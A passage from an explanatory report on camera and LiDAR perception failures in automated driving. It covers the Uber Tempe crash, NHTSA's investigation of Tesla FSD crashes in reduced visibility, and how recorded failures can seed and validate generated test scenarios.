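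Perception errors were only one of several causes of the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. The vehicle's factory-fitted emergency braking was also switched off during automated driving.

Uber later recreated the crash in simulation with newer software that keeps an object's history when its classification changes. According to Uber, this version would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and braked in time. The company had changed the software after the crash, so passing this test is weak evidence of how it would handle other people crossing. Varying the pedestrian's walking speed, clothing and the angle of the bicycle would make a harder test.

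### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating crashes in glare, fog and dust involving Tesla cars that were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect the road and other vehicles. Tesla began removing radar in 2021. It also introduced software that is supposed to recognise when a camera's view is degraded and warn the driver.

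In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla FSD crashes in reduced visibility, which it upgraded to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the evaluation, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that its view was impaired, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more incidents that may be related.

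NHTSA was still gathering evidence for the investigation in July 2026. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked Tesla for crash videos, data logs and detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also requested material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the engineering analysis as ongoing. Such an analysis can lead NHTSA to seek a recall, as Transport Topics explains, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective.

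The crashes are good evidence that poor visibility can make this camera system fail on real roads without giving the driver enough warning. The alleged defect is the system's failure to recognise degraded visibility and warn the driver, not its use of cameras alone. By Tesla's own analysis, an update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. Even if that is right, it doesn't show what would have happened in the other six, or whether an earlier warning would have prevented any of them.

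The investigation also doesn't compare Tesla's cars with similar cars that have LiDAR or radar. NHTSA asked for the monthly distance driven in each mode, but not in each type of weather, so those figures wouldn't give a crash rate in fog. The crash count may also be too low, since NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. LiDAR would probably have helped more in glare than in thick fog or dust, which can also weaken laser returns. To tell whether LiDAR would have prevented a particular crash, investigators would need to know how much laser light the vehicle ahead would have returned in those conditions.

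### Seeds and checks for generated failures

Recorded failures make good seeds because a real system has already had trouble with them. A tester could take the objects that StreamPETR missed and TransFusion-L found, then vary the light, weather or traffic around them. Each recording contains matching camera and LiDAR data. Objects that both detectors missed are also worth testing, but the tester should first check that at least one sensor recorded enough of the object to detect it.

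Crash reports can supply a sequence of events even without the original sensor data. The Tempe report gives the vehicle's speed, the pedestrian's starting position and the timing of each classification. A tester could put the pedestrian and the bicycle into a joint generator's scene layout and search for small changes that make a modern system misjudge her path. The Tesla crashes would be more useful if their videos and logs were public. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal crash records raise questions about what the public can learn from them. Even with the videos, a tester would have to generate the LiDAR data, because the cars had no LiDAR.

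Testers can also use recorded driving to check whether a generator produces realistic failures. For ordinary nuScenes driving between 10 and 30 metres, the LiDAR detector finds 54% of the objects that the camera detector misses. A tester could generate ordinary scenes with a similar mix of objects, run the same two detectors at the same thresholds, and compare the resulting percentage with 54%. A result of 20% might mean that the generator is leaving objects out of the scans or repeating the camera's mistakes, while 95% might mean that the generated LiDAR data is too clean. With 200 camera misses, the sampling error on a result near 54% would be about 7 percentage points.

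The tester should do this before searching for failures, because a search deliberately changes the mix. A matching percentage wouldn't prove that individual failures are realistic. It also couldn't validate generated fog or darkness, because Cao and colleagues did not analyze weather or lighting. The tester would need real recordings made in fog or at night for that, and should keep the recordings used for checking separate from the seeds.
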